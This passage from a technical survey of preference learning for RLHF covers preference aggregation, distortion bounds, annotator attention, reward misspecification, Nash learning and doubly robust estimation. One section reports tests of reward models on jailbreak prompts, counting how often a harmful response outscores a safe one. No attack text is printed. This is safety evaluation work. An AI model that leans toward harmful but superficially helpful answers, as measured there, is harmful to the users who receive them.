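Near-duplicates have a similar effect. The more paraphrases of one answer a language model generates, the more every other answer's score depends on how it compares with that one. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone still has to define how close two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

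Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win and thinks B is its main rival can help A by marking B as worse than responses that are terrible.

All of this assumes an unrestricted reward class. Halpern and colleagues report that a fitted linear reward model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

### An experiment with two sets of instructions

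Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a public Anthropic dataset where they knew the hidden context. For half of the comparisons, annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't learn which instruction produced which label.

They trained one reward model on each half and one on the combined data. They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on non-harmful prompts.

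Their proposed remedy is *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. One version fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and variance $s^2(y)$, and predicts choices with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s^2(y_1)+s^2(y_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. Both can score responses in a risk-averse way, by the 1st percentile of the distribution rather than the mean, which penalizes responses that some annotators would probably hate.

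| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

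The standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time, probably because that response is more helpful in a narrow sense. The best distributional model reduced this to 13.4% but lost 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. The improvement came entirely from risk aversion. Without it, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one.

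The distributions would also have given a developer who didn't know about the two sets of instructions a reason to investigate. In the normal version, the text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a language model on these rewards, so their effect on a finished chatbot is unknown. And when the developer knows which instruction produced each label, as here, it is simpler to train two reward models and decide explicitly how to combine them.

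Distributional preference learning doesn't recover average utility either. In the 60/40 example, the version that uses normal distributions can predict that A wins more than half the time only if it gives A the higher mean. It would therefore wrongly rank A above B, as the standard model does, unless risk aversion happened to reverse the order.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use *distortion* to measure how much utility a method can lose. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means that people might get, on average, only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

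In this model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z)))$. The number $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they like better. With $\eta = 10$, a utility gap of 0.1 gives the better response 73% of the votes. The 60/40 example fits this setup if the 60% get 0.2 from A and nothing from B, while the 40% get 1 from B and nothing from A. Average utility is then 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, so choosing A instead of B reduces average utility by a factor of 3.3.

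With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 5 when $\eta = 10$. The factor comes from the curve of $\sigma$. When someone is nearly indifferent, the win rate rises by $\eta/4 = 2.5$ per unit of utility. Over the full range from 0 to 1, it rises by only 0.5. Mild preferences can therefore count for five times as much, per unit of utility, as strong ones.

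A population like the one in their proof shows how this hides the best response. Suppose 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and 0 from any other, while everyone else gets 0 from $a$ and 0.01 from each of the others. Each response then wins half of its comparisons, so no method can find $a$ except by luck, even though its average utility of 0.048 is about five times that of any other response. Choosing another response loses only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, despite the large ratio, and the loss may be similarly small in other worst cases.

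*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy the KL limit allows. Write $U$ for average utility, $\pi_N$ for the policy it finds and $\pi^*$ for the best allowed policy. Because $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against $\pi^*$, bounding $\sigma$ by straight lines with the two slopes above gives

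$$0 \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\,U(\pi_N) - \Big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\Big)\,U(\pi^*)$$

Rearranging this gives exactly the lower bound. The guarantee only limits how bad the outcome can be, but in the 60/40 example Nash learning would still choose A, because A wins 52.8% of the time.

RLHF does worse in theory. Without a KL limit, it picks the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and at most of order $\eta^2$. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) have since lowered the upper bound for the Borda count to about $\eta$, twice the best possible distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF here because the analysis doesn't restrict the policy class.

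With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\eta$. For example, let $\eta = 10$ and consider three responses. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from $c$, 0.1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$, but 3 people in 10,000 like only $b$ and get 1 from it. If almost all comparisons are against $c$, then $b$ wins about 3.5 in 10,000 of its comparisons with $c$, mostly because of those few people, while $a$ wins about 2.7 in 10,000. The fitted reward therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, although $a$ would win 73% of direct comparisons between them. If the starting model hardly ever produces $c$, and the KL limit keeps it that way, training shifts the policy from $a$ to $b$, even though the average utility of $a$ is over 300 times higher.

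This requires comparisons of responses that the starting model almost never gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper. When the starting model produces responses as often as they appear in the comparisons, RLHF with a cap on the size of rewards has a distortion of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant. With a mismatch, the bound also grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. The exponential result is therefore of little concern to a developer who collects comparisons on the starting model's own responses, but more of a concern to one who reuses a dataset of other models' responses.

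### What anonymous labels leave out

The 60/40 population produces the same labels as a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.11. Average utility is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second, so no procedure that uses only anonymous labels can identify the better response in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this kind of result for annotators who always choose the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice model, including Bradley-Terry.

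A model with a separate reward for each group could represent both populations perfectly, but one anonymous comparison per person isn't enough to determine the groups.

A second label from each person helps a lot to distinguish these two cases. If people judge the same pair twice, independently each time, they make the same choice 87% of the time in the 60/40 population, but only 50% of the time if everyone prefers A by 0.11. In practice, people remember their first answer, so a second comparison on a similar pair would be a better test. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers letting annotators abstain, since a forced choice makes indifference look like disagreement.

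Two labels per person still don't reveal how strongly the 40% feel, because a preference of 10 and one of 1,000 produce the same labels. Strength only shows in comparisons close enough to make people hesitate. Proofs that a few labels are enough therefore assume some structure that connects one comparison to another. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator determine the whole distribution of preferences if rewards are linear in known features and mild conditions hold. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) instead assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, pairwise choices don't determine the distribution, but choices of the best of three do. These choices also contain information about which responses appeal to the same people.

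Without such assumptions, Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much people disagree about each comparison, and correct the DPO loss accordingly. The correction is an approximation that works best when people's preferences aren't too far from the average. In the 60/40 example, they are too far from it for the approximation to be accurate. Given the true average and variance, the corrected formula predicts that A wins 88% of comparisons. The uncorrected formula predicts 6%, and the real figure is 53%.

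They also found an exact method for equally large groups, which requires a label from every group on every comparison and uses only the unanimous ones. It works because the odds that a person chooses A over B are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is that person's utility gap. Multiplying the odds for all the groups adds up the gaps:

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_k}$$

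In the 60/40 example, a panel of five would have three people who prefer A by 2 and two who prefer B by 10. The gaps add up to −14, five times the true average of −2.8. A unanimous panel almost always chooses B, but only about one panel in 590 is unanimous, so each usable verdict takes nearly 3,000 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard the split verdicts. Fitting a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores would use all the labels, but it requires training and storing several models.

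An experiment with Llama-3-8B tested the unanimity method on three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model fitted to anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one fitted to unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The simulation kept drawing labels from the three groups until they agreed, so collecting the unanimous labels would have required far more annotation. The standard method's 89.6% suggests that disagreement between groups doesn't always make the learned reward much less accurate.

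Some developers already have the information they need. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked responses to hundreds of prompts each, on average, but the usual fit ignores who made which comparison. Collecting several labels per person is of no use unless the method links them, and Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both RLHF and Nash learning when each person gives many labels. (Forty contractors are also a poor sample of the public, however many labels they give.)

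### Whether average utility is the right target

So far, B has counted as the right answer in the 60/40 example. The classic argument for this is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society must maximize the sum of individual utilities.

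There is also a practical argument for weighted averages. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's reward, so a rule like "help whoever is worst off" can give different answers for rewards that fit the labels equally well. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem.

Still, it isn't obvious that 40% of people should get their way because they feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits the influence of extreme views, and Halpern and colleagues note that it favors broadly acceptable responses. Some people may want more equality than an average provides. If one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1, the averages are equal, but many would choose the first.

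The units are also a problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, preferring B by 10 just means almost always choosing it. A careful annotator with a mild preference might do that, while a careless one with a strong preference might not. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats differences in consistency as differences in competence. Its model has one reward for everyone and a reliability score for each annotator, from 1 for an ideal annotator to −1 for an adversarial one. This is sensible for catching spammers, but people who sincerely want the opposite of the majority could get negative scores.

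Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to aggregate preferences a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who fits a single reward to everyone's labels also makes that choice, probably without meaning to.

### Separate rewards for people or groups

Personalization avoids the question when different users can get different responses. In the 60/40 example, if each person's less-liked response counts as 0, giving everyone A yields an average utility of 1.2, and giving everyone B yields 4. If the developer instead asks each person to compare A and B once and gives them the one they chose, the average is 5.06 out of a possible 5.2. One label per person is enough here, and nobody has to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

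Real users ask about thousands of things, so a label on one question has to inform the answers to others. One person's 20 comparisons are too few to fit a reward model with thousands of weights, so training also has to use other people's labels. For example, the model might learn a few typical sets of preferences from users with many labels, then use a new user's first few labels to pick the set that fits best.

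Recent work has looked for other ways to learn from a small number of labels. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabeled responses, which a language model can generate cheaply, and repeatedly turns them into extra training signals for a particular user. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so the method first subtracts each pair's mean score to make scores comparable across prompts. Xu and colleagues report that the unlabeled responses help when labels per user are scarce, and their tests included real users' comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers. This is encouraging, but the extra signals can't contain preferences that were never reflected in the user's own labels.

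A new user has provided no labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalized reward models usually rely on a user identifier or interaction history, and adapts several of them to use a summary of the user instead. An accurate summary gives the model part of the hidden context as an input.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A developer can still check how such a policy treats different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether one policy can meet the optimal distortion bound for many overlapping groups at once without far more data. Such a guarantee would protect a minority from a policy that does well only on average, but the developer would have to choose the groups in advance.

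## Annotators who do not choose as the model assumes

Annotators' choices can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when all the annotators want the same thing. For example, an annotator might compare two equally fluent answers to a question about a child's dose of a painkiller, one of which gives ten times the safe dose. Anyone who checked the dose would strongly prefer the other answer, but an annotator with 40 seconds for the comparison may not check, and would then choose almost at random.

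Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes such choices with the formula

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)} \;=\; c + a\,\Delta^*$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing $y_1$, which in the Bradley-Terry model equals the reward gap. $\Delta^*$ is the true reward gap, as the annotator would judge it after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative number $a$ is the *attention* the annotator gives the pair. The *default* $c$ represents anything that sways the choice regardless of quality, such as the order of the responses or their formatting. When $a = 1$ and $c = 0$ for every pair, the equation reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

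The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of gathering information. If each unit of information costs $\kappa$, the best choice rule multiplies the payoff gap by $1/\kappa$, so attention is low where $\kappa$ is high. Xing treats the formula as a simplification motivated by the theory, not a full derivation from it.

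A comparison can be hard because the two responses are close in value, or because the difference between them is hidden. The labels may look the same in both cases:

| Situation | True gap | Attention | Default | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| Hidden | 4 | 0.025 | 0 | 52.5% |
| Hidden, and the worse response looks better | −4 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 52.5% |

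A Bradley-Terry fit gives the first response a reward advantage of 0.1 in all three rows. If the second row describes the painkiller answers, and the starting policy gives each of them half the time, then after training with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy still gives the dangerous dose 27% of the time. In the third row, training makes the dangerous answer more common.

Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice frequencies exactly. Even if every default is zero, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority does will fit, given suitable attention levels. More labels of the same kind would only make the 52.5% estimate more precise. A larger reward model doesn't help either, and a Bayesian prior would resolve the ambiguity by assumption.

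### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can also put the wrong response first even when there are no defaults and the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The last column of the table uses $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Better response wins |
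|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon$ | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | 88% |

Perhaps C has an obvious flaw that annotators notice next to B, but A's advantages take work to see. When log-odds are small, $\sigma$ is nearly a straight line, and the Bradley-Terry fit reduces to least squares. With equally common pairs and C's score set to zero, it minimizes

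$$(r_A-r_B-\varepsilon)^2+(r_A-\varepsilon)^2+(r_B-5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon$ and $2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon$, so

$$r_A=\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon,\qquad r_B=\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon,\qquad r_C=0$$

B ranks above A because it has a higher Borda count, even though A is better and wins most of its comparisons with both B and C. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, B wins an average of 64% of its comparisons with the other two because it beats C so often, while A wins 60%.

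The exact fit at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives A a score of about 0.98 and B a score of about 1.11. A policy that starts out producing A and B equally often and trains on these scores with $\beta = 0.1$ ends up producing B 3.4 times as often as A. If it trained on the true rewards, it would produce A 22,000 times as often as B.

Unlimited labels in the same proportions would give the same result. Different proportions can fix it. For small $\varepsilon$, A comes first if annotators compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, but the developer would have to know which pairs need the extra weight. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, the fit would shrink or stretch the true rewards and keep their order.

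### The cycle test

A developer can check whether any set of scores reproduces the choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over B are $r_A - r_B$, so adding them up around a loop gives

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

Xing shows that the converse also holds if comparisons connect all the responses, so in that case scores that reproduce the choices exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. In the example, the sum is $\varepsilon+5\varepsilon-\varepsilon=5\varepsilon$, so no scores reproduce the choices.

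This can happen even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 7.4 to 1 for B over C. Bradley-Terry then requires odds of 11 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

Passing the test doesn't show that the fitted reward is right. If annotators consistently favor confident writing, the default for each pair is the difference between the two answers' confidence scores, and these differences also sum to zero around a loop. Suppose a confident answer is worse by 1 but gets a default of 1.5, with attention equal to 1 for every pair. The reward model then scores that answer 0.5 higher than the better one. The model fits the choices perfectly, and no check on the comparisons alone would reveal the error.

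### How many labels low attention costs

Suppose two responses differ by $\delta$, there is no default, and the developer knows $a$ but not which response is better. To identify the better one with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, any method needs at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{a^2\delta^2}$$

independent labels, as Xing proves. Because attention enters as a square, a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels. For example, with $\delta = 1$, a majority vote needs 11 labels to be right 95% of the time at full attention, and about 1,080 at a tenth of it. With no attention, no number of labels is enough.

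This complicates a common way of saving on labels, which is to send annotators the pairs that the reward model is least sure about. The method is used because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a label tells the developer most about the reward gap when annotators would split near 50–50. But if they split evenly because nobody notices the difference, each label is a coin flip, and the method could use many of its labels on the comparisons that annotators are worst at.

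### Votes from Chatbot Arena

To see whether real choices fail the cycle test, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of contests) and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. Removing models no longer connected to the main group left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

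The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the vote-weighted sum of squares. Some of this is chance, because even votes that follow Bradley-Terry exactly will produce a cyclic part in a finite sample. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated the votes from it 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of runs ($p = 0.008$).

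The deviation is statistically clear but tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise. For an evenly matched pair, the corrected loss is about the same as predicting 50% when the true figure is 52%. A developer who only wanted to predict these votes could ignore it.

The result also depends somewhat on how Xing handles the data. It holds with minimums of 50 or 200 votes per pair ($p = 0.046$ and $0.008$), but counting ties as half a win for each side weakens it to $p = 0.06$. The estimated excess is largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but there are too few votes for a firm conclusion ($p = 0.088$). Xing considers this pattern suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but math answers can also be hard to check, and they show no excess.

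Low attention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many people and prompts, and disagreement between people can produce cycles on its own. The items being scored are also whole language models, not single responses. Even if each vote follows Bradley-Terry exactly, average win rates across prompts generally won't when one model is much better at code and another at poetry, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear. So the test shows that no single score per model fits the votes exactly, but it doesn't show whether one score per response would.

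Attention could still be a large problem even though the misfit is small. The cyclic part does not increase when a hidden flaw makes every comparison look even, or when a default favors the same style everywhere.

### Judging rewards or decisions

Annotators may also judge by a different criterion from the one the choice model assumes. In robotics and games, they usually compare short clips, and the standard model assumes they prefer the clip with more total reward, known as the *partial return*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were.

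They measure this by *regret*, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible play would collect from that point on. Imagine a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50–50 split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

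The two models also treat lucky outcomes differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game on a 10-by-10 grid. A delivery van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move also cost money, with adjustments for the road surface, coins and roadblocks. The subjects played several rounds, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

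The researchers had written the game's rewards, so they could calculate what each model predicts. On held-out preferences, the log-loss was 0.62 for partial return, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 54%. It was 0.57 for regret (57%), compared with 0.69 for guessing (50%). Regret describes people's choices better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

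The choice model mattered most when there were few labels. With about 180 preferences or more, rewards learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. These results include a second batch of clips that the researchers collected specifically to help the partial return model. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

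More labels don't always correct the partial-return model's errors. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no predicted preference. In the robot example, rewards of +1 and −1 per step fit the choices equally well, but a robot trained on +1 would avoid the goal forever to keep collecting reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that a reward model learns the wrong quantity if people choose based on regret but the model assumes they choose based on partial return. Its scores estimate the *advantage*, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. These estimates can still be useful, since picking the action with the highest advantage is optimal and requires no planning ahead.

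The distinction mostly disappears for single answers from a language model. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start from the same point, run to the end and have no random events, which describes two complete responses to one prompt. The distinction matters again when annotators judge one turn of a longer conversation. A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, but it may be the best decision, and annotators may favor it because of the answer it leads to.

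### Which errors reward inference tolerates

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies this question for rewards inferred from a person's actions, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the reward class.

Among the models they consider, Boltzmann rationality is the most robust to misspecification. It is close to Bradley-Terry and assumes that the chance of a person taking an action grows exponentially with the action's value. A reward learned under this assumption has the correct optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But the reward ranks all policies correctly only if the model is wrong about nothing except the temperature, which sets how random the choices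 are.

Suppose three actions have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The inferred reward ranks the first action highest but reverses the other two. The reversal is harmless if the first action is always available, but it would matter for a policy with a KL penalty, which still takes all three some of the time.

The other results are less encouraging. A method that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error at all. Under all the usual models, a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The test in these results is strict, since the learned reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, so a slightly wrong discount rate may fail it but do only slight damage.

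The tolerance of the Boltzmann model is compatible with Xing's example, where the better response always wins the majority and the fit still puts B first, because the two results concern different kinds of data. When a person chooses among three actions at once, some reward always reproduces the choice frequencies exactly. Three pairwise comparisons give three frequencies for only two reward differences, so there may be no exact fit, and Skalse and Abate exclude that case.

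Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how large the error in the inferred reward can get. They first show that when actions are continuous, for any dataset they can construct a person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet whose inferred reward is far from the true one. But this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

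Their second result assumes that the probabilities of actions respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never reverses the choice. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{k}\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model}\big)$$

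where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $k$ measures the strength of the log-concavity. If the model is nearly right about people's behavior, the inferred reward is nearly right too.

Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the assumed human model affects the inferred reward, using grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They simulated shortsighted players and players who misjudged the physics, then collected flights from ten real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot toward the real ones. The unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so inferring it is much easier than learning what makes a good answer.

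The bound gives little assurance about hidden differences because it compares behavior with the model's predictions under the true reward. For the painkiller answers, Bradley-Terry with the true gap of 4 predicts that 98% choose the safe dose, but only 52.5% do, so the model is badly wrong there. The developer doesn't know the true gap and sees only that a gap of 0.1 fits the choices perfectly.

Learning the choice model along with the reward doesn't easily solve this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews earlier attempts and a proof that if a method learns both from the same behavior and prefers simple explanations, degenerate solutions will always fit.

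### Preference models and Nash learning

One alternative to scoring each response separately is a *preference model*, which takes both responses as input and predicts how often people choose the first. This lets it represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version that computes a score for each pair, which changes sign when the responses swap places. The paper also proposes splitting preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part.

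Without a reward to maximize, developers can turn to Nash learning and look for a policy that no other policy beats. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as a game between two policies:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which always exists, even when every response loses to some other response, because the policy can randomize among responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the equilibrium is also unique when the game includes a KL penalty.

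Munos and colleagues show how the result differs from RLHF with an example of three types of people comparing three responses. The first type always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type chooses at random on the other two pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, a majority prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, $y_1$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_2$.

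The Nash policy gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. The fitted reward is slightly higher for $y_1$ than for the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty always gives $y_1$. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, RLHF switches entirely to $y_2$, while the Nash policy barely changes. A KL penalty reduces the contrast. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting shares, RLHF gives the responses 45%, 23% and 32% of the time.

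Nash learning also solves Xing's example. A wins a majority against both B and C, so the equilibrium without a KL penalty is always to give A. The preference model represents each pair's preference frequency separately, so B's large margin over C doesn't improve its result against A.

But Xing points out that such a method learns the observed choices, which may not reveal the true reward gaps. Suppose C is so attractively formatted that it beats A 60% of the time, and the other frequencies stay the same. The Nash policy then gives A 66% of the time and B and C 17% each, for an average true reward of about 1.5 out of a possible 2. RLHF without a KL penalty would always give B, for a reward of 1, but Nash learning still gives C, the worst response, a sixth of the time. Mixing responses makes more sense when people have different tastes than when one response is best and annotators failed to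 notice.

### Doubly robust estimation

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use an idea from medical statistics to estimate a policy's *total preference*, which is how often people prefer its responses to those of the reference policy that generated the labeled responses. They train the policy to maximize this estimate, which uses a preference model and an estimate of the reference policy. With enough data, the total preference estimate is accurate if either of these is correct.

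The method starts with the preference model's prediction and adds a correction based on the actual labels. The correction weights each label's difference from the prediction, with more weight on responses that the new policy gives more often than the reference policy did. If the preference model is right, these differences average to zero, so the weights don't matter. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error.

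For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the new policy always gives A. The new policy's total preference is 60%, because half of its comparisons are ties between A and A. A preference model that scores A and B equally predicts 50%. In the half of the pairs that compare A with B, A wins 20 percentage points more often than predicted. The weight for A is $1/0.5 = 2$, and the formula averages over the two responses in each pair, so the correction is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times2\times20 = 10$ points. Adding this to the predicted 50% gives the correct 60%.

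If the developer also believes that the reference policy gave A 80% of the time, the weight drops to 1.25 and the estimate drops to 56%. When both parts are wrong, the estimate's error is proportional to the product of their errors, so halving both of those errors cuts the estimate's error to a quarter.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the pattern with movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and they knew the right answer. The estimate hardly improved after 800 comparisons when the preference model was random and the reference policy was wrong, but it did much better when either one was right. For dialogue, they trained one language model with their method and another with standard RLHF, using the same Bradley-Terry preference model. GPT-4o judged the first model's responses better 57% of the time. On a broader set of instructions, their method did about as well as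 versions of DPO that allow for mislabeled comparisons.

The method corrects errors in predicting annotators' choices but can't correct the choices themselves. Total preference is also a Borda count, in which each response is compared with responses drawn from the reference policy. In Xing's example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, if the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, total preference is 57% for A and 59% for B. With enough data, doubly robust estimation would estimate both accurately and pick B.

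Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, add a flexible preference model to the training of an ordinary reward model, which makes the fitted reward vary less from one sample of labels to the next. Their theorem splits the policy's shortfall into a term for misspecification, which their method does not change, and terms that shrink with more data. Training with the extra model therefore needs fewer labels, but the reward still converges to the same best-fitting reward as it would without that model.

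### More time and help for annotators

If annotators overlook a difference, the most direct remedy is to help them see it. When attention is low, the information in a label grows with the square of attention. If annotators double their attention by taking three times as long, the same budget pays for a third as many labels, but each carries four times the information, so the total rises by a third. If they need five times as long, the total falls by a fifth.

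Better attention can also correct a ranking that more labels can't. In Xing's example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, doubling annotators' attention to the pair A and C raises A's win rate against C from 60% to 69%, just enough to put A first. The extra attention has to go to the right pairs, because doubling it for B and C, which annotators already compare well, would increase B's lead.

Help could mean access to sources, a tool that runs the code, or an AI assistant that points out possible mistakes. Researchers study such methods under the name *scalable oversight*. Xing argues that they are valuable to the extent that they raise attention where it matters, but leaves how much they do so in practice to future experiments. An assistant could also do harm if annotators adopt its opinion, since that would change the default without raising attention.

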